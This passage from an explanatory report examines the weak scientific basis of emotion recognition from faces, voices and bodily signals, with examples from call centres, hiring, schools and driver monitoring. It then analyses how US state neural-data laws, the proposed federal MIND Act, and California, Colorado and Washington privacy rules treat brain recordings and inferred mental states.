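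The meanings of facial expressions also differ somewhat between cultures. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, which Cowen also worked on, reports a study in which tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and said what they meant. A neural network found 28 distinct dimensions of expression, whose meanings were 63% the same across countries. Because participants were interpreting faces they had copied, the study does not show that people make those faces when they have the corresponding feelings.

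Evidence from remote societies is sparser. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in such societies during emotional events. In an early experiment, US students watched nine Fore people from Papua New Guinea pose facial expressions of emotion and chose from six words to label each one. They identified happiness 73% of the time and anger 51%, but fear only 18%, about the rate of a random guess. Trobriand Islanders, also from Papua New Guinea, read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear as a threat.

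### What heart rate, eyes and muscles add

Bodily signals are harder to fake than a smile, which makes them attractive to companies. They mostly show how aroused or alert people are, and reveal much less about which emotion they feel. A racing heart can come from fear, excitement or climbing the stairs. Medical Xpress reported that Barrett's group pooled hundreds of studies and found that heart rate, breathing and blood pressure vary widely within every category of emotion, with no single bodily pattern for anger or sadness.

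Eye tracking measures where a person is looking and how long their eyelids stay closed, which is good evidence of visual attention and sleepiness. Pupil size is a less certain sign of arousal because it also responds to light. EMG electrodes on the face can detect movements too faint for a camera, but they don't make it any easier to infer a feeling from a movement.

Combining signals can help when one resolves the ambiguity of another. If a woman's heart is racing and her gaze is fixed on an approaching lorry, fear is a good guess. But that guess depends largely on knowing about the lorry, which a product that combines a face camera with a heart sensor would not detect. Software can also estimate a pulse from tiny colour changes in the skin on video, so a company with access to the woman's video calls could estimate hers without selling her a device.

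### Why most alarms can be false

Cameras that look for distress have the same problem with false alarms as chatbot companies that look for suicidal users. In January 2021, police in the Indian city of Lucknow announced a plan for five cameras that would scan women's faces for distress and alert officers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* (2022). The report gives no accuracy figure, but suppose, generously, that the software correctly classified 90% of distressed women and 90% of the others. If the cameras saw 10,000 women in a day and 1% of them were in distress, the software would correctly flag 90 women and wrongly flag 990.

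- Of the 100 distressed women, the software flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 others, it wrongly flags 10%, or 990.
- It therefore raises 1,080 alarms, and 990 of them, about 92%, concern women who are not distressed.

In general, if p is the share of people in distress and a is the accuracy for both groups:

share of false alarms = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [p × a + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

If 100 of 10,000 people have a condition, software that is 99% accurate both for people who have it and for people who don't will raise 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Software that never raised an alarm would also be 99% accurate overall. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the vendor also states how common the condition was among the people tested.

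Even software that detected scowls perfectly would not reliably detect anger. Suppose people are angry 10% of the time, and scowl in 25% of their angry moments and 5% of the rest. The 5% is invented because studies rarely report this rate. Out of 1,000 moments, people would scowl in 25 when angry and 45 when not. The software would miss three-quarters of the angry moments, and nearly two-thirds of the scowls it found would have another cause.

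### Call centres

Call centres have gone furthest with emotion-reading AI, because they already record their workers' voices. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a conversation is. Union representatives said these scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%.

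Employers can reasonably argue that software can score every call, while a supervisor who listens to only a handful may happen to hear the worst ones. Scoring every call removes that kind of bad luck but not consistent errors. If software marks down a particular accent, it does so on every call, and averaging a thousand calls does not correct the error. Union representatives at eight call centres raised this worry about accents, and another about neurodiverse colleagues. Developers and managers typically told staff that the software analysed only the technical content of calls. The representatives doubted this, but neither they nor the workers could check without access to the scoring rules. Workers resented the software less where a manager could overrule a score.

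In a first-person account for the ACLU of Florida, a tax associate at the software company Intuit describes receiving an unusually low rating for following call scripts because an AI system failed to recognise the associate's Deaf accent. Intuit moved the associate to another role and did not correct the problem. The system was not judging emotion, but emotion software that works from a transcript would be affected by the same mistakes.

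American companies have used voice analysis for years. MetLife's system tracks agents' energy, pace and tone, and shows a picture of a coffee cup to those who sound tired, Tech Brew reports. The union federation behind a Californian bill on workplace surveillance says the software also showed supervisors which workers had received the most prompts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). Cox Communications and Teleperformance have used AI ratings of agents' empathy in performance reviews, Bannon writes.

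Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian healthcare provider, objected to similar software. In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing a tool that assessed empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients on its advice lines, nurses said in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). One nurse, who asked for anonymity, said the AI "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition against it and the tests ended that November, though managers told the union that the programme might return. Kaiser would not answer questions about the tool, including whether it had told patients, but said that people review and oversee any tools it uses in its call centres. No published comparison of the scores with patients' opinions of the nurses settles who was right. Such a comparison would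 be easy to make by asking patients whether the nurse seemed to care.

Some products in this market don't infer emotions. HR Dive reports that Burger King's "Patty", an assistant in employees' headsets, can detect phrases associated with friendliness, and that the company told the Associated Press it was for coaching and not for tracking individuals. Detecting "please" and "thank you" requires no theory of emotion, but a manager who uses the result to judge how cheerful an employee feels is assuming that polite words reflect feelings.

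### Meetings, hiring and classrooms

Office workers now face similar tools, such as MorphCast, which analyses people's faces as they talk in video meetings. The Decoder reports that when Ellen Cushing, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, tried it on herself during a meeting with her boss, it rated her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". These ratings are hard to prove wrong because most people feel a little of each in most meetings.

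HireVue offered employers software that assigned qualities to candidates based on their facial expressions, speech and intonation in video interviews. The Tony Blair Institute reports that the company stopped analysing faces in January 2021 because it feared for its reputation. Errors in hiring are especially hard to discover because rejected candidates seldom learn why they failed, and the employer never sees how well they would have done the job.

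Schools have mostly wanted to measure attention. In 2018 a high school in Hangzhou, China, drew wide press coverage for classroom cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds and classified their expressions. MorphCast has licensed its technology to a program that monitors schoolchildren's attention. Supporters argue that, since emotions affect learning, online lessons could adapt when pupils become bored or confused. But a pupil can stare at the screen while thinking about lunch or look out of the window while working out the answer, and pupils who know about the camera can learn to look interested. The European Union now prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that California passed a ban for employers in September 2026.

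### Drivers

Driver monitoring has a much stronger scientific basis than emotion recognition, because it mostly detects sleepiness and distraction. Long blinks and a nodding head are closely tied to falling asleep, and developers can check a system against brain recordings or against how well the driver stays in lane. Distraction is simpler still, because a driver who has looked at her phone for three seconds is in danger whatever she is thinking. False alarms also do less harm, since the driver only hears a beep, whereas a call centre worker may lose pay.

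A European Union regulation from 2019 requires new vehicles to detect drowsiness and distraction. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the regulation is expected to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. Mining companies can also buy SmartCap, a headband that estimates fatigue from EEG.

Other systems infer a driver's emotions from heart rate and the skin's electrical conductivity, and they face the same difficulties as emotion recognition in general. A single product may use the same camera to detect closed eyelids and to infer anger. Business groups opposing the Californian bill listed tools that detect unsafe driving among the legitimate uses it might prohibit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied more generally that employers could keep using surveillance tools for safety as long as the AI in them did not infer a worker's emotional state. A system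 can warn a driver whose eyes have been shut for two seconds without inferring emotion.

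## What do US neural data laws protect, and what do they leave out?

Six US states have enacted laws that name neural data: Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut, Vermont and Delaware. Their definitions are generally based on measurements of the nervous system, so a mood that software infers from someone's messages, voice or face almost always falls outside them. The laws also leave out some measurements that devices take from the body, and which ones they leave out varies by state.

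Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted five states with neural data laws in July 2026, and Delaware became the sixth when its governor signed a law on 2 September. Most of these laws add neural data to the sensitive data covered by a general privacy statute, so that statute's other provisions determine who must comply and what consent they need. Montana instead amended a law on genetic information. Vermont passed two acts within a month of each other, one of which imposes no duties.

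| Law and start date | Protected data | Consent rule | Who must comply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058, August 2024 | Neural data from the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Opt-in | Organisations with data on 100,000 Coloradans a year, or 25,000 if they also gain from selling data | Arguably, neural data that nobody uses for identification |
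| California SB 1223, January 2025 | Neural data from the central or peripheral nervous system | Opt-out: people can limit its use and stop its sale or sharing | For-profit businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, or that trade in data on 100,000 people or households, or that earn half their revenue from such trade | Anything "inferred from nonneural information" |
| Montana SB 163, October 2025 | "Neurotechnology data" from the central or peripheral nervous system | Express opt-in, with further consent for sharing, marketing and sale | "Entities" that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data; some rules for government agencies | Downstream physical effects, such as pupil dilation |
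| Vermont H.814, May 2026 | "Mental and neural data privacy", undefined | None | Nobody | No duties and no enforcement |
| Connecticut SB 1295, July 2026 | Neural data from the central nervous system | Opt-in, including for sale, and only for reasonably necessary uses | Organisations with data on 35,000 residents, or with any sensitive data, or that sell personal data | Peripheral signals |
| Delaware HB 380, January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal a sensitive category | Opt-in, and only for necessary and proportionate uses | Organisations with data on 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if more than 20% of revenue comes from selling data | Inferences that reveal no listed category |
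| Vermont S.71, January 2028 | Neural data from the central nervous system | Opt-in, and only for reasonably necessary uses | Organisations with data on 35,000 residents, or sensitive data on 3,000, or that offer data on 3,000 for sale | Peripheral signals |

Size thresholds matter a lot in a young industry. Suppose a start-up has sold its EEG headband to 2,500 people in each of Connecticut, Vermont, Delaware and Colorado, earns little and sells no data. Connecticut's law applies to it because handling any sensitive data has been enough since July 2026 (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*). Vermont's S.71 will not apply until the start-up has 3,000 users in the state, Delaware's law until it has 10,000 and Colorado's until it has 100,000.

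### Colorado: must the data identify someone?

Colorado's law came first and has the widest definition. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. The definition does not exclude behaviour or bodily signals. Taken alone, it might cover heart-rate data from a chest strap, since nerves help to set the pulse.

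The difficulty is that the bill's list of sensitive data covers neural data only indirectly, through the term "biological data". The bill defines biological data as data from measuring a person's body or its activities that someone uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes". It then adds that biological data includes neural data.

The day after the governor signed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported that it protected brain data only when companies collected the data to identify people, not when they inferred emotions from it. On this reading, the neural data provision would not require the company to get consent from the woman with the headband, because it identifies her by her account and uses her brain recordings only to produce the label "low mood". The provision would rarely apply to other headband makers either, since few of them use brain signals to identify customers.

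The law firm Hunton reads the bill differently. *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* points out that the definition of neural data contains no identification requirement of its own. If the closing sentence makes all neural data a kind of biological data, a company's purpose in using it does not matter. The bill's opening declaration supports this reading, because it lists biological data and neural data as separate additions to sensitive data and attaches the identification condition only to biological data. The legislature also justified the bill by what neural data can reveal about "health, mental states, emotions, and cognitive functioning", which would be an odd reason for a law that did not cover those uses.

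Fortune's reading still has some support in the text. A declaration of purpose helps to interpret a statute but does not override its definitions, and the word "includes" often introduces an example that must itself meet the general test. The same list also covers genetic or biometric data that "may be processed" to identify someone, a looser test that the legislature did not use for biological data. Hunton's reading is better because Fortune's would defeat most of the legislature's stated purpose, but a company that never asked for consent would have a respectable defence.

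### California: what does "inferred from nonneural information" exclude?

California defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" that is not "inferred from nonneural information".

The second condition was a late addition. According to *SB 1223* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, an earlier draft followed Colorado in defining neural data as whatever neurotechnology could measure. The analyst found this definition circular and noted that its meaning would change whenever the devices improved. Without the exclusion, dropping the reference to devices might have left a definition that covered any measurement of a human being, since everything people do comes from the activity of their nerves.

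The technology industry group TechNet, writing for a coalition of trade associations, had raised the same problem. It argued that data about how someone moves a mouse could become sensitive under the bill, and it also worried about cars that watch drivers' eyes for fatigue. TechNet wanted the bill limited to technologies that directly measure the brain. California kept the peripheral nervous system in its definition and relied on the exclusion to leave out mouse-movement data.

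The exclusion removes less than it may appear to. The woman's messages to her chatbot and the "low mood" label that software draws from them both fail the first condition, because nobody measured her nervous system. Both would probably fall outside California's definition even without the second condition.

On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only guesses about nerve activity based on behaviour or bodily effects. A smartwatch company might use sweat and pulse to estimate the activity of the wearer's sympathetic nervous system, the nerves that prepare the body for "fight or flight". The company could fairly say it was measuring the nervous system, but the exclusion would stop the estimate from counting as neural data. On a wide reading, the exclusion covers every conclusion about a person that rests on nonneural information, including conclusions about her moods, beliefs and plans.

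The narrow reading fits the committee's explanation better, since the committee feared that ordinary behaviour would count as a measurement of nerves. The chatbot's label is not neural data on either reading. However, the phrase limits only the definition of neural data, so inferences like this label can still be personal information under the other categories in California's privacy act.

The two readings give different results when a company combines neural and nonneural data. Suppose the headband's app feeds a model with the woman's EEG, her heart rate and the wording of her diary, and the model outputs "low mood". On the narrow reading, the label could still be neural data, because it came partly from measuring her brain and is not an estimate of nerve activity. On the wide reading, the company could argue that the label was at least partly inferred from nonneural information. If that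 argument succeeded, a company could remove a brain-derived label from the law's protection by adding a heart rate sensor. A court would probably resist that result, but the definition gives no rule for deciding how much nonneural information is too much. The question will come up often, because companies commonly combine signals to improve these products.

When the EEG alone produces the label, the exclusion of conclusions from non-neural sources helps the woman. Legislators would have had little reason to exclude such conclusions if the definition covered only raw recordings, so the wording suggests that conclusions from neural information count as neural data. The sensitive category is also wider than neural data itself. Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) notes that it consists of personal information that "reveals" neural data, and a label can reveal something about the recording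 behind it.

Neural and nonneural information are also hard to separate, because most brain measurement is indirect. EEG measures voltage at the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen. The committee's analysis treated both as neural because they detect the effects that neurons have on their immediate surroundings. It treated pupil dilation, muscle movement and breathing rate as nonneural because they are more distant physical effects of neural activity. This distinction is workable, but it isn't in the statute, which leaves "nonneural information" undefined.

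California's protection is modest even for data that clearly qualifies. A consumer can tell a business to use her neural data only as necessary to provide the goods or services that an average customer would expect. This right would let the woman stop the headband company from using her recordings to choose advertisements, but not from calculating her mood, because that is the service she bought. The right also applies only when a business handles sensitive information to infer characteristics about a consumer. California's act treats inference as the main danger when the source is a brain recording, yet its definition of neural data excludes inferences from other sources.

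### Montana: downstream effects and a missing company

Montana wrote the committee's explanation into law. The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) excludes nonneural information from neurotechnology data, and defines it as information about the "downstream physical effects" of nerve activity. The committee's examples of these effects were pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate.

The exclusion covers most of what software can observe about a body without recording its nerves. Speech, facial expressions, typing, posture and gaze all depend on muscles, so the term "motor activity" probably excludes them all. Heart rate and sweating are not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) treats sweating as excluded. In its example of a person wearing an EEG headset during a memory test, the brain's electrical signals are neurotechnology data but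 the person's sweat is not. A virtual reality headset that records EEG and tracks pupils could therefore produce both protected and unprotected data about the same moment of stress.

Farahany and Ienca's category of cognitive biometric data would add those signals. Earlier studies showed that they reveal arousal and attention much better than they reveal particular emotions, which gives some support to treating them less strictly. But a company that knows what a person was looking at when her pupils widened may learn more from the pupils than from a noisy EEG recording.

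Montana's drafters copied the committee's examples but not California's rule, and the difference could matter. California excludes information inferred from nonneural sources, which covers a conclusion such as "she is stressed" drawn from a pupil measurement. Montana excludes information about physical effects, which covers the measurement but, read literally, does not clearly cover the conclusion. One could argue that Montana protects the conclusion, because its definition includes "data associated with neural activity" and any mental state is associated with neural activity in some sense. A court is unlikely to accept this argument, because it would bring back nearly everything that the exclusion takes out.

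The consent rules are the most detailed of any state's. A company needs express consent before it collects, uses or discloses the data. It needs separate express consent to pass the data to a named third party or use it beyond the product's main purpose, and express consent again for marketing or sale. It also needs express consent to give the data to the person's employer, or to health, life or long-term care insurers. People can see their data, delete it and withdraw their consent.

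However, it is doubtful that these rules bind a headband maker at all. They apply to an "entity", and Montana's legislature kept the old definition of that word, which covers organisations that offer genetic tests directly to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data. A company that records brain waves but handles no genetic data does neither. The definition of express consent also still refers only to genetic data. A court could reason that the legislature plainly meant to regulate neurotechnology companies, since the act's title refers to bringing neurotechnology data within the statute. But courts are often reluctant to impose duties on businesses outside a clear definition, and the legislature could close the gap with a one-line amendment.

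Montana's rules for its own government agencies do not depend on that word. The agencies may collect or use neurotechnology data only under a specific state law, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena. Most of the other statutes are consumer laws that regulate companies, so this part of Montana's act may prove more useful than the part on business.

### Connecticut and Vermont: only the brain and spinal cord

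Connecticut avoided the problem of mouse movements by leaving the peripheral nervous system out of its definition of neural data. The definition covers any information that comes from measuring the activity of a person's central nervous system (Moore & Van Allen, *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year*, 2026). Another Connecticut bill from 2025 would have covered the peripheral nervous system as well (LegiPlex, *Substitute Bill No. 1356*).

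The choice matters most for muscle-reading wristbands, which have reached shops faster than many brain sensors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) describes how Meta's Neural Band detects an intended movement before it is visible and now lets some users write messages by moving a finger on any surface. The band records electrical activity in the forearm, so its data falls outside Connecticut's definition. In Colorado, the data probably counts as a measurement of the peripheral nervous system, subject to the dispute over identification.

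It is less clear whether California's and Montana's laws protect data from devices that read muscle signals. The electrical signal in a muscle is an effect of nerve activity, and "motor activity" is nonneural. But the signal arises where the nerve meets the muscle, so it resembles the effects on neurons' immediate surroundings that California's committee accepted as neural. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that protection for such devices often depends on unsettled definitions.

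Connecticut's and Vermont's neural data laws contain no exclusion for nonneural information. Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin (2026), in *State of Mind*, say that state definitions generally leave out inferences from heart rate or facial expressions, but only California and Montana wrote that exclusion into their statutes. In Connecticut and Vermont, one could in theory argue that a chatbot that infers depression from text is indirectly measuring the brain, as fMRI does through blood flow, but this stretches the word "measuring" too far. An fMRI scanner responds to physical changes in brain tissue, while a chatbot works from words that a person chose and that may hide what she feels.

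Vermont's S.71 uses Connecticut's definition and, like Connecticut's law, limits what a company may do with the data even after a person consents. According to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a company needs consent and must also show that its processing is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes it collected the data for. If a person agreed to use a meditation app, the company would still not be allowed to sell what it learned to advertisers. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through misleading design.

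Cooley sees two weak points in the necessity rule. A company that trains its own model on users' recordings to improve the same app has a credible argument that the training is part of the service. A more aggressive company might announce at the start that it collects the data partly for advertising or licensing, and then claim that these uses are necessary for its announced purposes. If courts accepted the second argument, the necessity rule would add little protection beyond consent.

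Vermont's other act has broader language than any other state's neural data law, but the least legal force. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), known as H.814, recognises each person's right to "mental and neural data privacy". No other state neural data statute names mental privacy alongside neural data, and on a natural reading the phrase could cover a chatbot's inferences about a person's mental state. But H.814 defines none of its terms and imposes no duties on companies. Legislators had removed its enforceable privacy rules and a ban on devices that bypass a person's conscious decisions without consent. A state advisory council must propose definitions by 15 January 2027, so Vermont could still define mental privacy to cover more than neural data.

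### Delaware and the inference rule

Delaware has come closest to covering inferences as well as neural recordings. From January 2027, its law will treat neural data as sensitive, along with any inference used "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that people will also be able to see the inferences companies have drawn about them.

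This could help the woman with the chatbot, though not because of the neural data provision. If the company infers from her messages that she has depression, that inference reveals a health condition, which was already a sensitive category in Delaware. An inference that she is in a low mood tonight, distrusts her doctor or plans to resign on Friday falls outside the listed categories, unless the context makes it reveal something about her health, religion or another protected subject.

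### Why the line has held

The Neurorights Foundation, which sponsored California's bill, has worked to keep inferences from behaviour and bodily signals out of these laws. In its 2026 briefing for Vermont's legislators, the foundation reported that Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut had all considered and rejected protecting data inferred from nonneural biosensors, such as fitness trackers, and it advised other states not to try. The American Medical Association took the same position in June 2025, when its delegates voted to oppose broadening the "consensus medical definition" of neural data to include such inferences.

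The Foundation gives two reasons. It considers biosensor data much less sensitive than neural data, and it observes that every additional category of data leads another set of companies to oppose the bill. The voting record supports the second reason. California's bill passed with no votes against it, and Montana's drew only one across both chambers. That is a good argument for passing a narrow law first, but it has no bearing on how much a heart rate or a diary can reveal. The medical association called biosensor data a distinct category with "its own independent qualities and regulatory needs", which implies that it needs separate regulation.

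### Bills in Virginia, Alabama, Illinois and New York

According to Cooley (2026), legislators in six states introduced nine neural data bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Most followed the models set by existing laws, sometimes with corrections. California's AB 1883, on workplace surveillance, began with SB 1223's definition of neural data.

- **Virginia** HB 654 would have added neural data to the state's definition of biometric data, and so to its sensitive data.
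- **Alabama** HB 263 took its definitions from Colorado. It named neural data separately in each of its restrictions, so companies could not have argued that the restrictions applied only to data used for identification.
- **Illinois** SB 2994 followed Montana in amending a genetic privacy law and excluding downstream effects. It also defined the companies that must comply as those that sell neurotechnology or handle the data it produces, which avoids Montana's mistake. The bill would have barred employers from using such data in most decisions about workers.
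- **New York** A10008 and S9008, two versions of a budget bill, used California's definition but imposed duties only on data brokers, meaning companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship.

A second Illinois bill, HB 5179, the *Protection of Neural Data Act*, defines neural data as information that "concerns" nervous system activity and that a neural device can monitor or record. This definition could reach further because it does not require anyone to have taken a measurement. But the bill imposes duties only on those who use a neural device, a term it limits to devices that can modify how the central nervous system responds. The duties would therefore not apply to a chatbot company, and might not apply to the maker of a headband that only records.

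None of these bills had become law by July 2026, when Pluribus News made its count. Of the two Illinois bills, HB 5179 went further on the available record. A committee approved it on 26 March, according to LegiPlex's *Privacy-Neural Data-Devices* (2026). The Illinois legislature that received both bills sits until January 2027.

### The federal MIND Act

The broadest definition in any of these proposals is in the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act), a federal bill that Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced in September 2025. The bill would not directly regulate companies. Its definition of neural data is conventional, covering measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system made with neurotechnology.

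The bill then adds a second category, "other related data". According to Covington (2025), this covers biometric, physiological or behavioural information from which someone could infer, predict or reveal "cognitive, emotional, or psychological states or neurological conditions". Examples include heart rate variability, eye tracking, voice analysis, facial expression recognition and sleep patterns. The category would include a call centre worker's voice and the pupil measurements that Montana excludes. It depends on what someone could learn from the data, rather than on the data's source as in the state laws.

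Typed messages are a less certain case. They are behavioural information in the ordinary sense, and a model can infer an emotional state from them. But all the named examples are signals from the body, and the list ends with other signals "derived from consumer devices, wearables, or biosensors". The woman's messages might qualify because a phone is a consumer device. A company could reply that the drafters had sensors in mind.

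The wide definition would only set the scope of a government study. The bill would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to spend a year studying how companies and agencies use neural and related data, what gaps existing law leaves and what Congress should regulate. The White House science office would then write guidance for federal agencies, which could not use neurotechnology in ways inconsistent with the findings. A company that inferred people's moods from their voices would face no new duty until Congress passed another law. This may explain why the sponsors could include voice and face data, which state legislators had left out of laws that apply to businesses.

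The MIND Act had not advanced by May 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine did not expect it to do so in an election year. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

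## Do general US privacy laws cover inferred mental states?

Some general US privacy laws cover inferred mental states, and they cover more than the neural data provisions do. In California, a company that infers "low mood" from the woman's chatbot messages will often have to show her that label if she asks, although it is not neural data. Colorado and Washington generally require consent before a company infers that someone has a mental health condition. Feelings, beliefs and plans unrelated to health get much less protection.

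### California: a right to see the label

California added neural data to the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a general statute about personal information. The act covers any information that a business could reasonably link to a particular person or household, including inferences the business draws to create a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes".

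Under the act, people can ask a business for the personal information it has collected about them. Assemblymember Kevin Kiley asked the attorney general whether this right covers inferences that a business makes itself, since one could argue that the business creates them rather than collecting them. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, the attorney general's formal answer, Bonta and Lee (2022) rejected that argument because the act gives people a right to information collected "about" them, which is broader than information collected from them.

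An inference has to meet two conditions. The business must have drawn it from the kinds of information that the act lists, such as purchase records, online activity and audio. The business must also have used it to build a profile, so the use must be connected with predicting, targeting or affecting a person's behaviour. A business that keeps the label "low mood" to decide when to offer the woman a paid subscription has built a profile, but one that works out someone's full postcode to deliver a parcel, then deletes it, has not.

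The second condition matters for estimates that a language model makes without recording them. AB 1008, a 2024 amendment, clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. But an estimate of sadness that softens one reply and then disappears is more like the deleted postcode than a profile, so the woman would probably have nothing to request.

Businesses had warned that disclosing inferences could reveal trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that a company's algorithm may be a secret, but the act requires the company to disclose only the inferences the algorithm produced about one person. A company that refuses must explain why and cannot simply claim "trade secret." The opinion is advisory, so a court could disagree, though California courts usually give such opinions weight.

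### Why access is weaker than protection as sensitive data

The woman can see the label, but that does not allow her to stop the company from using it, and she may not be able to have it deleted. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a deletion request as one for information that the business collected "from the consumer". She can have her messages deleted, but perhaps not the label, because the company made it. The same distinction between collected and inferred information gave her access to the label.

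Her right to correct the label is clearer, since it covers any inaccurate information a business holds about her. If the business got the wrong information from someone else, it must either tell her the source or tell the source about the error, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. She can also opt out of the business selling the label or sharing it for advertising on other services. Opting out has little effect on a company that matches advertisements to users itself, as OpenAI does.

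If the label counted as sensitive, she could also limit the company's internal uses of it. Besides neural data, California treats as sensitive any personal information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health". A label of depression fits this well, particularly under the 2022 opinion's reasoning that a business "collects" the inferences it makes. A label of "low mood" fits less clearly. The contents of emails and text messages are also sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, as the chatbot company is for everything she types to its chatbot.

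Even when an inference is not sensitive, a business may use personal information only for purposes people would reasonably expect, or for disclosed purposes compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Any other use requires consent. The agency gives the example of a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect their location. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes could similarly argue that she did not expect it to score her mood for advertisers. But expectations depend partly on what companies tell people, so a prominent notice would weaken her argument.

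California's medical confidentiality law gives stronger protection to users of some apps. Since 2023 it has covered information about a person's "inferred or diagnosed" mental health or substance use disorder collected by services that market themselves as helping with mental health. That would probably include a depression score from an app such as Ash, but not the same score from a general-purpose chatbot.

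### What California's rules on profiling add

The regulations that took effect in January 2026 define profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as mental health, interests, predispositions or behaviour. The list does not name emotions, beliefs or intentions, though some would count as interests or predispositions. The regulations separately define physical or biological profiling, which covers the analysis of faces, voices and gestures, and they give inferring emotion as an example.

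These definitions matter only where a duty depends on them. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses technology to make a "significant decision" without human involvement must tell people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology, and usually let them opt out or appeal. Significant decisions concern lending, housing, education, work or healthcare, and the regulations expressly exclude advertising. A company could therefore infer that the woman is sad and advertise comfort food to her without triggering these duties. A call centre that set bonuses from emotion scores would be making a significant decision, but the duties would not apply if a supervisor understood the scores, reviewed them with other relevant information and had the authority to change the result.

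The risk assessment requirement applies more widely. A business must complete an assessment before inferring the mental health, interests or predispositions of employees, students or job applicants by systematically observing them. It must also complete one before selling personal information, handling most sensitive information or training emotion recognition software on people's faces or voices. In one of the agency's examples, an employer plans to film job interviews and use such software to decide whom to hire.

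The risk assessment is meant to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself judges whether they do. The agency or the attorney general can require the business to submit the full report within 30 days, but the regulations give the people concerned no right to read it. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the regulations took effect.

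### Colorado: consent for the inference

Colorado's privacy rules directly regulate "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, mental or physical health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. The Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data* requires companies to get consent before processing such inferences. A company that wanted to infer depression from the woman's messages would have to ask her first, whereas in California she would have to find out about the inference and object.

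Under a narrow exception, a company can make these inferences about people over 13 without consent if a reasonable person would find the purpose obvious from the context. The company must also delete the data and the inference within 24 hours, and cannot share them or use them for any other purpose. A chatbot that detected signs of depression, offered a helpline number and kept no record might qualify, but a company that kept a history of its users' depression scores would not.

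Solove argues that inferences are a problem for every law that gives extra protection to sensitive data, because companies can derive sensitive facts from ordinary ones. If a shop can infer pregnancy from cotton ball purchases, deciding which data is sensitive becomes nearly impossible. Colorado avoids part of this problem by attaching the duty to the inference, so the purchases remain ordinary data until the shop uses them to predict a pregnancy.

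Solove's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that people agree to share data after receiving a notice that cannot cover conclusions nobody yet knows how to draw. Colorado's rule partly addresses this by requiring new consent when a company later draws such a conclusion. Solove would expect that consent to help little, because most people do not read privacy notices and cannot judge the risks.

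An inference outside the listed categories is still personal data, so Coloradans can see it, correct it and have it deleted. They can also opt out of profiling, but the Colorado Department of Law's *Scope* limits that right to profiling used in decisions about matters such as lending, housing, insurance, education and employment. The mood of someone who is not depressed would seldom affect such a decision.

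### Washington: health inferred from anything

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health status. Most of what it covers falls outside HIPAA. The definitions in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* include health information that a company has "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for instance with an algorithm or machine learning. California's definition of neural data, by contrast, excludes information inferred from nonneural information.

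The act also treats inferring health data as collecting it, so a company needs consent to infer someone's health status unless the inference is necessary for a product or service the person requested. An app that people download to track depression could rely on that exception, but a general chatbot that scored its users for depression in the background probably could not. Under the state attorney general's guidance, a retailer that assigns shoppers a pregnancy score from their purchases, much as Target did, is handling health data. Selling such data requires a separate signed authorisation.

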